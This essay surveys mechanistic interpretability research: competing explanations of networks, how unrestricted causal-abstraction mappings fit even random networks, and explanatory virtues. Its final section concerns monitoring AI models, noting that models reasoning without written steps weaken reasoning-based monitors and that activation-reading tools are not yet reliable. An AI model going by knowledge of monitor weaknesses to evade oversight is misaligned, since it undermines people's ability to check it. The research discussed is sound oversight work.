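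Méloux and colleagues also ask whether it matters that a network has so many explanations. Someone who wants only to predict and control the network can use any explanation that lets her do so. They suggest that people may want a single explanation partly for psychological reasons, since several incompatible ones leave the matter feeling unresolved. If so, people want one explanation partly because it would give them a sense of understanding.

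But there is also a causal reason to want fewer explanations. Two explanations that predict the same results in every test so far may predict different results for a change nobody has tried, and then at most one can be right. If they predict the same results for every possible change, the causal standard gives us no reason to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this last case to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

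Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should not assume there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to find out, without asking which level is the real one. This is a good reason to accept several explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't apply to the XOR network, where incompatible explanations answer the same question at the same level.

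### Mappings that can make anything fit

More generally, Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm that solves a task can count as a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different internal states, that for every possible output each layer has some state that leads to it, and that the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the order of the network's layers.

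The first two assumptions roughly explain why this is possible. If every input leaves a distinct trace inside the network, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from that trace and convert it into the algorithm's intermediate value for that input. The mapping can also match that value to an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The agreement comes from the mapping, so the network need not follow the algorithm's steps.

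Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. With complicated mappings, swaps had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so this result goes beyond it.

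They also followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most complicated mapping scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training began. A linear mapping, which can only form weighted sums of the internal values, distinguished trained from untrained networks much better. Its score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

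Like a feeling of understanding, a perfect score on swaps is evidence only if algorithms that a network uses get such scores more often than algorithms it doesn't use. With an unrestricted mapping, both kinds of algorithm can score 100 per cent.

Researchers could allow only linear mappings, but there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts in ways these would miss. They could also test the mapping on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it scored poorly. This suggests that it had memorised particular names rather than found the step the algorithm describes.

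Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing explanations of networks against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain the explanations are. A network with random weights can serve as a control, like the empty explanations in user studies.

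### Whether simplicity and unity are evidence

Better controls rule out explanations that would fit any network, but several explanations may remain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two research teams whose apparently valid explanations of the same model proposed contradictory mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework of explanatory virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They define virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and distinguish them from values, the properties that scientists in fact prefer.

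Simplicity is one of the virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations, and they describe three ways to measure it. We can count the things an explanation mentions, measure the length of its description, or measure the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation that mentions two very complicated things is simpler by the first measure than one that mentions three trivial things, but its description may be much longer.

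Another virtue of an explanation is that it connects separate observations. To measure this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume the explanation is true, divide the probability of all the observations together by the product of their separate probabilities, and take the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose a lender refuses two neighbours with the same postcode, and the explanation is that it refuses everyone from a fifth of postcodes, though we don't know which. Each refusal has a probability of 0.2, and so do both together, because the neighbours share a postcode. The product of the separate probabilities is 0.04, so the ratio is 5. If the explanation were instead that the lender refuses a fifth of applicants at random, the ratio would be 1.

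They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that any small change would either worsen the fit to the data or add complexity without improving the fit enough to justify it. The theory that bankers were punishing the town is easy to vary, because the applicant's brother could switch from punished people to punished addresses with almost no loss of fit or added complexity. A fourth virtue, fruitfulness, is success with data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.

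Fruitfulness is clearly evidence, because checking it means testing the explanation again, as Sutter and colleagues did when they changed the names. Simplicity can be evidence too. A simple mapping has less freedom to make a false hypothesis fit, so a false hypothesis is less likely to score well with one.

It is less clear that simplicity should decide between explanations of the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and report that they could not use simplicity to single out one explanation in their experiments. A shorter explanation is more likely to be true only if training tends to produce networks that use short methods. Training may do this, but researchers would have to test it.

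A unified explanation, one that covers many outputs, can be tested in more ways, and passing those tests is a reason to trust it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks may memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty shortcuts. A list of those answers or shortcuts would explain such a network better than a single elegant principle would.

Lombrozo's experiments also suggest that people like simple explanations more than they should, and there is little reason to think that researchers are different. A short explanation of a network may feel right to them because it is short.

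Experiments could partly settle whether a given property is a virtue or only a value. Researchers could build networks whose workings they know, produce several explanations that pass the usual swap tests, and see whether the simpler or more unified ones are correct more often. Without such results, preferring the simplest explanation that passes is partly a matter of taste. It may still be reasonable to start with the simplest, since it is usually the easiest to test.

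### Reading a model's activity as text

Some leading laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but a complete account had proved difficult. The team now prioritizes research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

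Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. To monitor such models, people may need to look at their internal activity directly.

Translating that activity into text has proved easier than explaining it completely. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

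One such tool, the J-lens, lists words for concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. It does this by estimating how small changes in a layer's values would affect later values. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of internal states which give poor readings and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, this version was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning.

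Filtering makes the output easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. People may accept a sensible list of words for the same reason they accept fluent written reasoning. Unlike with written reasoning, though, researchers can change the activity that the words came from.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a model's internal activity represents something. The activity must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the thing. Suppose a tool produces the word "nurse" while a model answers a question from a nurse. If the word appears reliably with nurses and not with other people, the activity meets the first criterion. To check the other two, researchers could replace the activity with the corresponding activity from a conversation with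 a pilot. If the model then answers as if the user were a pilot, the activity probably represents the user's job. If the tool's word changes to "pilot" but the answer stays the same, the tool may be reading something the model does not use.
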